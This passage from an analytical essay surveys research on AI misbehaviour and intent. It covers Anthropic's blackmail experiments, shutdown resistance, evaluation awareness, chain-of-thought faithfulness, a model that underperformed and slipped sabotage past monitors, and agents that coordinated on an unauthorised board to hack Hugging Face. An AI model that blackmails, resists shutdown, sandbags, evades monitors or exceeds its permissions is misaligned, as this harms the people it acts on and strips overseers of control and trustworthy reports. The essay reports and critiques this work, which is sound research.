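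### Blackmailing an executive

The experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, involved threats. A model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email. In the main version, its instructions were to promote American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it that afternoon with a model that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

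In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 made a conditional threat in the ordinary sense when it wrote to the executive, Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Anthropic tested 16 models on a text version and calculated each model's blackmail rate from 100 samples. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but a small addition by Anthropic raised its rate to 12 per cent.

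Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic did try to rule out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. According to Anthropic, the models preferred ethical methods when these could work. This suggests they used blackmail as a means, since a model aiming to hurt Kyle would have had no reason to prefer an ethical method.

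Anthropic also varied the model's reasons to act. In some versions, emails made it clear that the company would not replace the model. In others, the model had no goal that conflicted with the company's. When researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model misbehaved, but either one alone led some models to harmful behaviour. Self-preservation can't be the whole explanation, because some models misbehaved when they faced no threat of replacement. Loyalty to an assigned goal can't be the whole explanation either, because some misbehaved when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities.

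These comparisons are good evidence that the models responded to something in the situation, but they don't rule out that the models were following a plot. A secret affair, a deadline and a single way out are typical of a thriller. Removing the threat and the conflict removes most of the thriller too, so a model that was only completing the story would also stop. A better test would keep the affair, the deadline and the hostile executive, but add an email confirming that another system will carry on the model's work with the same goal. A model that used blackmail only to protect its goal should then not blackmail Kyle, while one that was following the plot might still do it.

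A year later, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, reported a rerun of the blackmail scenario and of a companion scenario about corporate espionage. This time the models refused or hedged. Developers may have made their models less willing to blackmail people, but the models may also have learned to recognise the scenarios, which had been public for a year. The study calls for harder and less public scenarios.

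### When the model says it is a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises, or states in its output, that it is being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models read transcripts and quite reliably distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations with users.

In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. An agent that blackmails people to avoid replacement would behave like this, because it has nothing to gain from blackmail if the replacement is fictional. An agent that wants to look harmless to its testers would also behave like this.

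However, Anthropic sorted these runs by what Claude said, not by what it had been told. Suppose Claude happened to start some runs in an alarmed tone, which made it more likely both to call the situation real and to threaten Kyle. The two would then occur together even if Claude's belief about whether the situation was real had no effect on its behaviour. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some runs realistic details and others obvious signs of a test, then comparing the overall blackmail rates of the two groups.

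A model's strike rate in a war game might exaggerate what it would do in a real crisis. A model that knows it is playing a game has less reason to hold back, since no one will die. Some models that refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike will decide whether to launch one in a game. Many people worry about the opposite error, that models behave better when they know they are being watched, which would make tests look too reassuring.

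### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Summerfield and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. The models had also been told to finish the problems, which they could not do if they shut down, so they may have been trying to complete the task rather than to stay switched on.

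Researchers at Google DeepMind re-analysed models' apparent resistance to shutdown in 2025 and found that clearer instructions changed the behaviour. A model determined to keep running would have had the same reason to resist under either wording, so the result suggests that at least some of the resistance came from confusion about what the models were supposed to do. As a further test, researchers could guarantee that another program would finish the maths. A model that resisted only to finish the task should then let itself be shut down.

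Unclear instructions explain the blackmail less well. Anthropic reports that models often disobeyed direct commands not to behave this way. A command not to blackmail anyone is hard to misunderstand, though it may still conflict with an instruction to put American interests first.

### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that much of the research on scheming by AI models repeats the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but few asked how often she produced combinations that made no sense.

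Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. The records fit a more ordinary explanation, that the apes had learned they would eventually get what they wanted if they kept signing.

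Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers print striking excerpts without showing how typical they are, leave out control conditions that could rule out more ordinary explanations, and don't say in advance what would count as evidence. They also describe what models do in words that assume a mind. Anthropic, for example, attributed the harmful behaviour in its experiments to "deliberate strategic reasoning". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which studies how such wording affects readers, reproduces the passage. The same objection applies to Payne's remark that crediting models with strategic calculations is "direct observation".

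Some of these criticisms don't apply well to the blackmail experiments, because Anthropic published rates as well as excerpts, tested 16 models and included a control condition in which the harmful behaviour disappeared. The comparison with Nim's trainers is more troubling, because Anthropic's designers blocked every other way out and so may have shown the models which answer was expected, much as the trainers did with Nim.

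Anthropic can reply that it was looking for early warnings. It wanted to find situations in which a model would do harm without being told to, and a contrived situation is good enough for that. An engineer who loads a bridge until it cracks learns how much it can bear, even if no lorry is that heavy. Summerfield and colleagues accept that publishing preliminary findings can be useful, and say they want stricter methods because they take the risks seriously. They distinguish between a model's capability to do something and its propensity to do it. Anthropic's scenarios are strong evidence that the models could choose blackmail, but weaker evidence of how readily they would choose it elsewhere.

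Ward and colleagues (2024) agreed that "intends" is contentious when applied to machines, so they gave it a meaning that researchers can test. On their definition, anyone who says that a model struck to regain territory is predicting that it would strike less often if the territory were secure. They can make this prediction without assuming that the model has a mind.

Mario Giulianelli, who co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, later led the grid-world study with Arghal and colleagues. It has the kind of control conditions the earlier paper called for, such as matched grids with and without the key. The trade-off is that the agent only has to walk across a grid, and nobody has yet run an equally controlled test on a model deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

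## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its move

Without such a test, much of the case for intent in Payne's games rests on the 780,000 words the models wrote. Payne had the models write an assessment and a forecast before each move, partly so that researchers could analyse whether stated reasons "actually inform decisions, or merely accompany them".

Even when a model writes its reasons before choosing a move, those reasons may not explain the move. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then chose a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Payne suggests that Claude's confidence in its own analysis encouraged it to take the risk. But the harness required every player to judge its own reasoning, so Claude may have written the sentence only because the prompt asked for a self-assessment. The transcript is consistent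 with both explanations.

How to read a stated reason also depends on what the model was asked to explain. Payne says Claude explicitly acknowledged a strategy of going further than its signals, and quotes it as writing, "I am escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action". The quoted passage compares Claude's move with its forecast of the rival's move and doesn't mention its signal. The harness had told Claude to explain any gap between its move and that forecast.

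### Planting a hint

A model's stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they might ask a model whether Alpha's army is larger than Beta's and, separately, whether Beta's is larger than Alpha's. If it gives arguments for "yes" both times, something other than those arguments has probably influenced the answers.

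In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. If the hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in five of those 20 cases, the model scores 25 per cent.

Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, but the results show that a fluent explanation can leave out something that changed the answer.

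They don't show that the rest of the rationale had no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's influence through a model's reasoning. They found 40 questions on which a hint made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of the chain of thought, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

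The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, although it could no longer see the hint. The rate usually rose gradually. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small steps, so it may be impossible to point to one sentence as the lie.

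A briefing could influence a model in the same way. A profile that calls a leader cunning might make the model focus on its rival's weaknesses and then attack because of them, without mentioning the profile in its reasons. Researchers could test for this by adding a line to the briefing that says an adviser favours a blockade. If blockades became more common but the model never cited the adviser in its rationales, the rationales would be incomplete, and readers couldn't tell this from the text.

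### Newer models

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's private thinking may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between the two. Payne prompted the models in his games to write their rationales, so these are closer to visible output than to private thinking.

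Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. A model that writes nothing false is still hard to monitor if it leaves out the factor that matters.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

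Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times so they can do more computation before producing any text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Most of OpenAI's findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and it reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. So the findings don't show that Astra would hide its aims in a crisis. But they do mean that finding no plan to attack in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none than the same finding would be for Sol.

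### Taking a reason away

The hint test shows what a rationale leaves out. To find out whether a stated reason affected a model's move, researchers can remove the reason and see whether the move changes.

Macar and colleagues tested how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected whether it chose blackmail. They ran four reasoning models in a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain off just before a particular sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times. If the outcomes stayed much the same when the new text lacked the sentence's content, that content had made little difference.

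A model may drop an idea and then come back to it two sentences later, so the researchers kept cutting and regenerating until the idea stayed out. They call the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They then measured its effect (in simplified notation):

$$\text{effect} = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A_{\text{absent}})\;\|\;p(A_{\text{present}})\,\big]$$

$p(A_{\text{present}})$ is the set of probabilities of six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, when the sentence is present. $p(A_{\text{absent}})$ is the set of probabilities of the same outcomes when the sentence's content never appears. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are and is zero if they are identical.

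Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. They stayed out after about one to four attempts, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and a model blackmailed in 60 per cent of runs, an effect of 0.003 would change that rate by about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models' talk of survival was mostly rationalisation.

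They call this a null result and don't claim that self-preservation played no part. They removed the sentences about survival but left the planned shutdown in the emails, and a model can respond to a threat without writing about it. In its original experiments, Anthropic varied the threat itself and found that it affected some models. Both results can be right if the threat influences the models and their remarks about survival have no additional effect.

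Researchers could use both methods on GPT-5.2's attack on turn 19, whose stated purpose was to "force a halt before Turn 20". They could regenerate the reasoning until it no longer mentioned the deadline and, separately, extend the game to 40 turns. Suppose GPT-5.2 attacked in 60 per cent of ordinary replays, 58 per cent of replays whose reasoning didn't mention the deadline, and 10 per cent of replays of the longer game. The deadline would then have caused most of the attacks, so GPT-5.2's stated reason would be correct, even though writing it down made almost no difference. If the rate instead fell to 10 per cent with either change, the deadline would have caused most of the attacks through the written reasoning.

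Payne's harness would make part of this fairly easy, because researchers could replace the reflection it passes to later phases without access to the model's internals. But they should sample the replacement from the model rather than write it themselves. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other models, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Someone who tried only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

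### A rhyme chosen in advance

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism that tests of faithfulness compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine how it works inside. The criticism applies to most of these methods, which could miss a plan that never appears in the text.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes by selecting possible rhyme words before it started to write a line of verse. Anthropic returned to rhyme in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers measured how small changes in a model's internal activity affect the words it goes on to produce, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. If the pattern for "fight" is strong, the model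 is in a state that, on average, makes it more likely to say "fight" now or later.

The researchers gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before it wrote the next line, the pattern for "fight" was already strong, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme was already influencing the words leading up to it.

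The stored word shapes what the model does next, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, so it is more than a prediction that happens to come true. But it has to last for only one line. GPT-5.2's supposed plan to hold back for 18 turns and then attack would have had to last across many separate prompts, and the rhyme experiment is no evidence that a plan could.

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to a strategic choice. The researchers showed a model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the latest result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Internal patterns for words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared before the model answered. When the researchers swapped these patterns, the model made the opposite choice. An internal state that represented a strategy therefore controlled the move, though the move was very simple and there was no opponent.

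### Reading a threat from inside

The researchers also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Patterns for "leverage", "blackmail" and "scandal" became strong as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it read about its shutdown. Just before its reply began, the strongest patterns included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs across six versions of the scenario, although the patterns alone would have led a reader to expect it. It had apparently registered the opportunity, and perhaps considered it, without adopting it as a plan.

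"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds. This is better evidence about evaluation awareness than Anthropic's earlier comparison, which sorted runs by what Claude had said, because the researchers intervened directly on the model's recognition that it was being tested.

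A pattern can also be present without affecting how the model does a task. When a model read a passage in Spanish, the pattern for "Spanish" was strong whether the researchers asked it to continue the passage or to name a famous author in that language. Replacing that pattern with the one for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that some routine processing bypasses these patterns, and warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too.

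The method also produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "strike", "city" and "fear" were all strong before GPT-5.2 chose its move, the model might be planning to strike a city, afraid that its rival would, or only processing the menu of moves.

Friedman and Duede argue that interpreting internal evidence requires evidence from behaviour, and their argument applies here. The researchers who labelled a pattern "fight" could do so only because they had measured its effect on what models say. To call a state an intention to attack, they would have to show that it guides the model's decisions as an intention would. Replacing it with an intention to blockade should change which forces the model moves, which options it rejects and how it responds when ships get through. If the replacement changed only the name of the next move, the state might be only a preference for a word.

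Internal evidence is still useful. Sonnet 4.5's 180 runs without blackmail looked alike from outside, and the researchers had to change something inside the model to learn that some of its restraint probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. But they still learned this by watching what the model did after the change.

### Asking a model what it meant

Another way to learn about a model's internal states is to ask it. But a real report is hard to tell from a plausible invention, since models are trained on many human descriptions of introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers addressed this by creating the internal state themselves. They recorded the activity associated with a concept such as "bread", added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected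 thought.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. These weren't lucky guesses, because Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to notice a concept in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 also described how the injected thoughts felt, for instance as unnaturally intense, but the researchers think it may have made up such details. A model's report can therefore be partly accurate and partly invented.

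A second experiment tested intention more directly. The researchers forced a model's reply to be a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. But when they added the internal activity for "bread" before the reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the activity after the reply did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of its earlier state.

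The researchers think the model checked roughly its own earlier prediction of what it would say. They call this a prior "intention", but it is much less than Bratman meant by the word. A model could correctly report that it had been about to write "strike" without having worked out how to carry out the strike, or being committed to it a moment later. In the experiment, the model also wrongly claimed as its own a word that the researchers had chosen, and defended it.

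### People also misreport their reasons

People do something similar when they confabulate, which is psychologists' term for giving a false explanation in good faith. In a study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

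*Verbalizable Representations* describes a close parallel to the photographs. The researchers found which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the other choice. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that choice. Its internal pattern for "BUT" was strong, yet it almost never objected. When the researchers instead started its reply with a factual error, or with a choice that made no sense for the person described, it argued for that opening only 3 per cent of the time.

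Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected itself or stopped on questions of fact, but on questions of preference it defended whatever was already on the page. Choosing between a strike and a blockade is more like a question of preference, so if the software drew "strike" when the model had been leaning towards "blockade", the model would probably defend the strike. A persuasive case for striking is therefore weak evidence that the model favoured a strike before it wrote the word.

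But confabulation doesn't remove a person's intention. The shopper was wrong about why she liked the stockings on the right, but she still meant to choose the best pair and to pick that one. Similarly, GPT-5.2 could have been wrong about why it attacked and still have intended the attack. Poor scores on the hint test are therefore no reason to think that models lack intentions.

The comparison doesn't show that models have intentions, either. If we ignore everything the shopper says, we still have good reason to think that she came to the shop on purpose and would go back if she left her bag behind. If we ignore everything GPT-5.2 wrote, we have only its moves. They are some evidence of what it was trying to do, since they changed sharply when there was a deadline, but we can infer less from them than we can from an ordinary person's life.

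A model's text may in one respect be better evidence than a shopper's explanation, because she gives her reasons after choosing, while a model that writes its reasoning first can use the text to reach its choice. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns inside Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school mathematics fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think writing out the steps replaced some of the computation that the model would otherwise have had to do internally. Long written assessments of a complicated crisis could help a model choose its move in the same way, but to show that they did, researchers would have to alter the text and see whether the move changed.

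In another respect, a model's text may be worse evidence than a person's account. The day after a decision, a person has some memory of making it, however unreliable. Payne's models couldn't see their own earlier rationales. If someone had asked GPT-5.2 on turn 19 why it had held back on turn 18, it would have had to infer an answer from the record of moves, as its opponent could.

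## What an adversary or investigator can infer from a model's threat or attack

A rival government usually has to infer from moves and messages alone what the other side meant, and who on the other side meant it. Governments had trouble with this long before language models existed. Their methods assume that a threat comes from someone who knows what they intend and has something to lose, which may not be true of a model.

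### Signals and indices

In a 1970 book, Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states use into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, the recall of an ambassador, or a promise not to invade, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest government. An index, such as an army having no fuel near the border, is evidence that observers trust because they think it is tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions. Jervis added that a state can start faking an index once it learns that others rely on it.

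A model's written reasoning is a poor index, though it may resemble a stolen cabinet memo, because text takes almost no effort to produce. A government that wanted to seem resolute could run its model 200 times on the same briefing and leak the most belligerent transcript. The transcript would be genuine, but the rival would learn very little from it about what the model usually does. The model's attack rate over many runs would be much harder to fake, but a rival would need the model, the prompt and the harness to measure it.

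In 1976, Jervis described a common error in reading such evidence, which is to see other governments as more centralised, and their conduct as more planned, than they are. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers at first thought the Soviet leadership had escalated deliberately.

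*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two crisis games held in 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, ran a state facing a nuclear rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other was told only that these were unknown. The players who had the estimate saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders, and agreed that the rival was signalling its disapproval of their conduct in the region. But the designers had scripted the rival's moves in advance to take the players up the escalation ladder. Players are supposed to treat the rival as a state, so this interpretation was hardly a blunder, but it shows how easily people can mistake a fixed series of hostile moves for a response to their own actions.

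Some players who wanted to send more surveillance to the region also feared that the rival's automated warning systems might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Knowing the rival's AI capabilities made no statistically significant difference to the players' first responses, but with only 29 players, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

### Threats that cost something

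If a bluffer can make the same verbal threat without consequence, a government that means its threat has to do something a bluffer would avoid. James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie his hands by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's mathematical model, no leader bluffs with either kind of signal.

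Suppose a leader who would never fight threatens war over a prize worth 10, and has a 40 per cent chance of getting it (the figures are invented). If the leader loses nothing by backing down, the bluff is worth 4 on average. If backing down means losing 8, the 60 per cent chance of that loss makes the bluff worth −0.8 on average. The leader will then keep quiet, so rivals can take a threat more seriously when they hear one.

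A model doesn't answer to voters. A failed bluff may humiliate its government, but this deters the model only if its training, instructions or prompt make it take the humiliation into account. In Payne's games, the prompt did this unevenly. The harness let older moves fade from a player's record of its rival, unless the rival had gone far beyond what it announced. If a player attacked after promising restraint, its rival's prompt therefore kept a record of the attack. But if it threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, the prompt was likely to drop the episode after a few turns, so bluffing did little lasting harm to its reputation.

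Fearon's argument also assumes that the sender knows how resolved it is and that the rival is trying to find out. A government that has handed decisions to a model may not know what the model will do. It could sincerely promise restraint, and the model could escalate soon afterward.

Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" seems to suit an unpredictable machine better. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recount his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. A government could likewise give a model some control over its weapons and tell its rival that the outcome is uncertain.

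This works only if the rival can see the danger and can end it by giving in. Random sampling may not meet either condition. A rival that doesn't know a move came from a random draw will take it for a decision, and if the model sometimes attacks after the rival has withdrawn, withdrawing protects the rival less.

A rival can also mistake a model's random output for a government's resolve. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is ready to fight a nuclear war over a province. A government that is ready would make a nuclear threat 90 per cent of the time, and one that isn't would bluff 10 per cent of the time. After a threat, the rival should put the chance that the government is ready at 50 per cent. Now suppose that a government that isn't ready lets a model write its messages, and the model makes a threat in 30 per cent of runs. The right estimate falls to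 25 per cent, so a rival that doesn't know about the model will think the government twice as likely to be ready as it is. A rival that does know may make the opposite mistake and ignore a threat from a government that is ready to fight.

### A threat nobody ordered

Suppose that a government uses an agent to handle routine messages to a neighbour during a border dispute. An officer has told it to keep the neighbour's troops from crossing a river, and has allowed it to send messages without approval. One night it writes that any crossing will bring a nuclear response. Nobody ordered the threat, and the agent has no access to weapons. The neighbour could be asking about the intentions of any of four parties, and the answers would tell it different things:

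| Whose intention | What would be evidence of it | What the neighbour would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | The agent makes the threat in most replays, but rarely when the troops are certain to stay put | What the agent may write next |
| The operator's | The officer asked for nuclear threats, or read a draft and let it go | Whether this officer will allow another |
| The developer's | The company trained the model to make such threats | How other governments' copies may behave |
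| The state's | Its leaders chose the threat, or learned of it and let it stand | Whether anyone is prepared to launch |

The officer intended to stop a crossing and was careless about the means, while the leaders were asleep and intended nothing. The developer may have trained the model to pursue its goals persistently without wanting it to threaten anyone. If the developer's own tests had produced similar threats, it could have foreseen this one, but that wouldn't show that it intended the threat.

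They can still adopt the threat in the morning. If they repeat it, it becomes the state's threat, whoever drafted it. If they say nothing and leave the troops in place, they benefit from a threat they never made, and the neighbour will reasonably assume they stand by it. A government that found this convenient might deliberately give its next agent the same freedom.

Withdrawing the threat is hard, because a government that had bluffed and then backed down would also blame the software. By Fearon's reasoning, a denial is believable only if it comes with actions that an insincere government would be reluctant to take. The leaders could shut the agent out of the channel, open its logs to inspectors, and move their launchers back to base in view of the neighbour's satellites. Moving the launchers would be better evidence than opening the logs, because a government planning an attack would be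 reluctant to move them but could select or forge the logs.

The neighbour most needs to know who controls the weapons. The agent here only writes messages, so even clear proof that the model meant its threat would be little help in predicting a launch. If the agent could also fire missiles, its intentions would matter more than the cabinet's.

### How the models read one another

Payne's players knew about as little about each other as the neighbour does. Each saw what its rival had announced and done, but none of its reasoning. Payne, who could read the reasoning, thinks Claude deceived its rivals when it went further than it had signalled. GPT-5.2, which could not read Claude's reasoning, attributed the same habit to "poor self-calibration". On that reading, Claude was bad at predicting its own behaviour and wasn't lying about its plans.

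A rival would have reason to expect Claude to go further than it announced, whether Claude is lying or can't predict its own actions. Penalties for lying may make a deceiver more honest, but they won't make a player better at predicting itself, and such a player's reassurances are unreliable even when they are sincere.

Another model in the tournament considered a similar pair of explanations, "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and decided to assume deception, which is the error Jervis warned about. That assumption may be prudent for a player that might not recover from a surprise. But the game's accident rule may have produced up to 44 per cent of the moves that went further than announced, and rivals couldn't tell which ones were accidents. A player that assumed they were all deliberate could have been wrong quite often, and would then have been retaliating for escalations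 its rival hadn't chosen.

A rival could infer almost nothing from one such move, but more from a series. The chance of an accident was at most 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action, so three accidents in a row would happen at most about once in 300 times. A rival that knew the odds could have inferred that a player which kept overshooting was either doing it on purpose or misjudging itself, but could not have worked out which, however many moves it saw.

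The players could have helped one another by admitting when an escalation was accidental. None did, and all three models at some point planned to exploit the false impression that it was deliberate. An admission might not have worked, since a player that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing. To be believed, the player would have had to follow the admission with action, perhaps by pulling its forces back on the next turn and losing territory.

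### How people judge automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. All participants first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK or other European countries. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The text said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

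The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. When a machine rather than Putin would decide, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent.

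That version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In a second experiment with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence because a real system might well have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the softer version with 117 members of the UK Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a machine would decide, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters,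 but they didn't test either explanation.

The public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, by more than 13 points in the first experiment. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this could help the side making the threat, because brinkmanship works by frightening people with risk. But a mistaken launch could happen even if NATO stayed out. Automation raised the perceived chance of attack by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it didn't, so, taken at face value, it gave NATO no extra reason to comply. Participants still became more reluctant to cross the line, perhaps because they didn't compare the two risks or thought of them over different periods. MPs didn't see a significantly higher risk of accidents from automation.

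These results apply only partly to language-model agents. The imagined system follows a fixed rule to launch if NATO attacks, which commits its owner to that response. An agent that samples its moves takes the decision away from the leader without committing anyone to a particular response. It might not fire after an attack, or it might fire without one. Its owner would take on much of the danger of the imagined system with less of its credibility. But if a government announced that "an AI" now controlled its missiles, many people would probably assume that it followed a fixed rule.

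### Judging a motive from the records

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' instructions did not allow the attack, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know it was happening. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first explanation, given that month, was that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

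A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different answer. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They believe the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

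The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible that way. Agents that decided their task was impossible looked for other ways to pass and found each other on the board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

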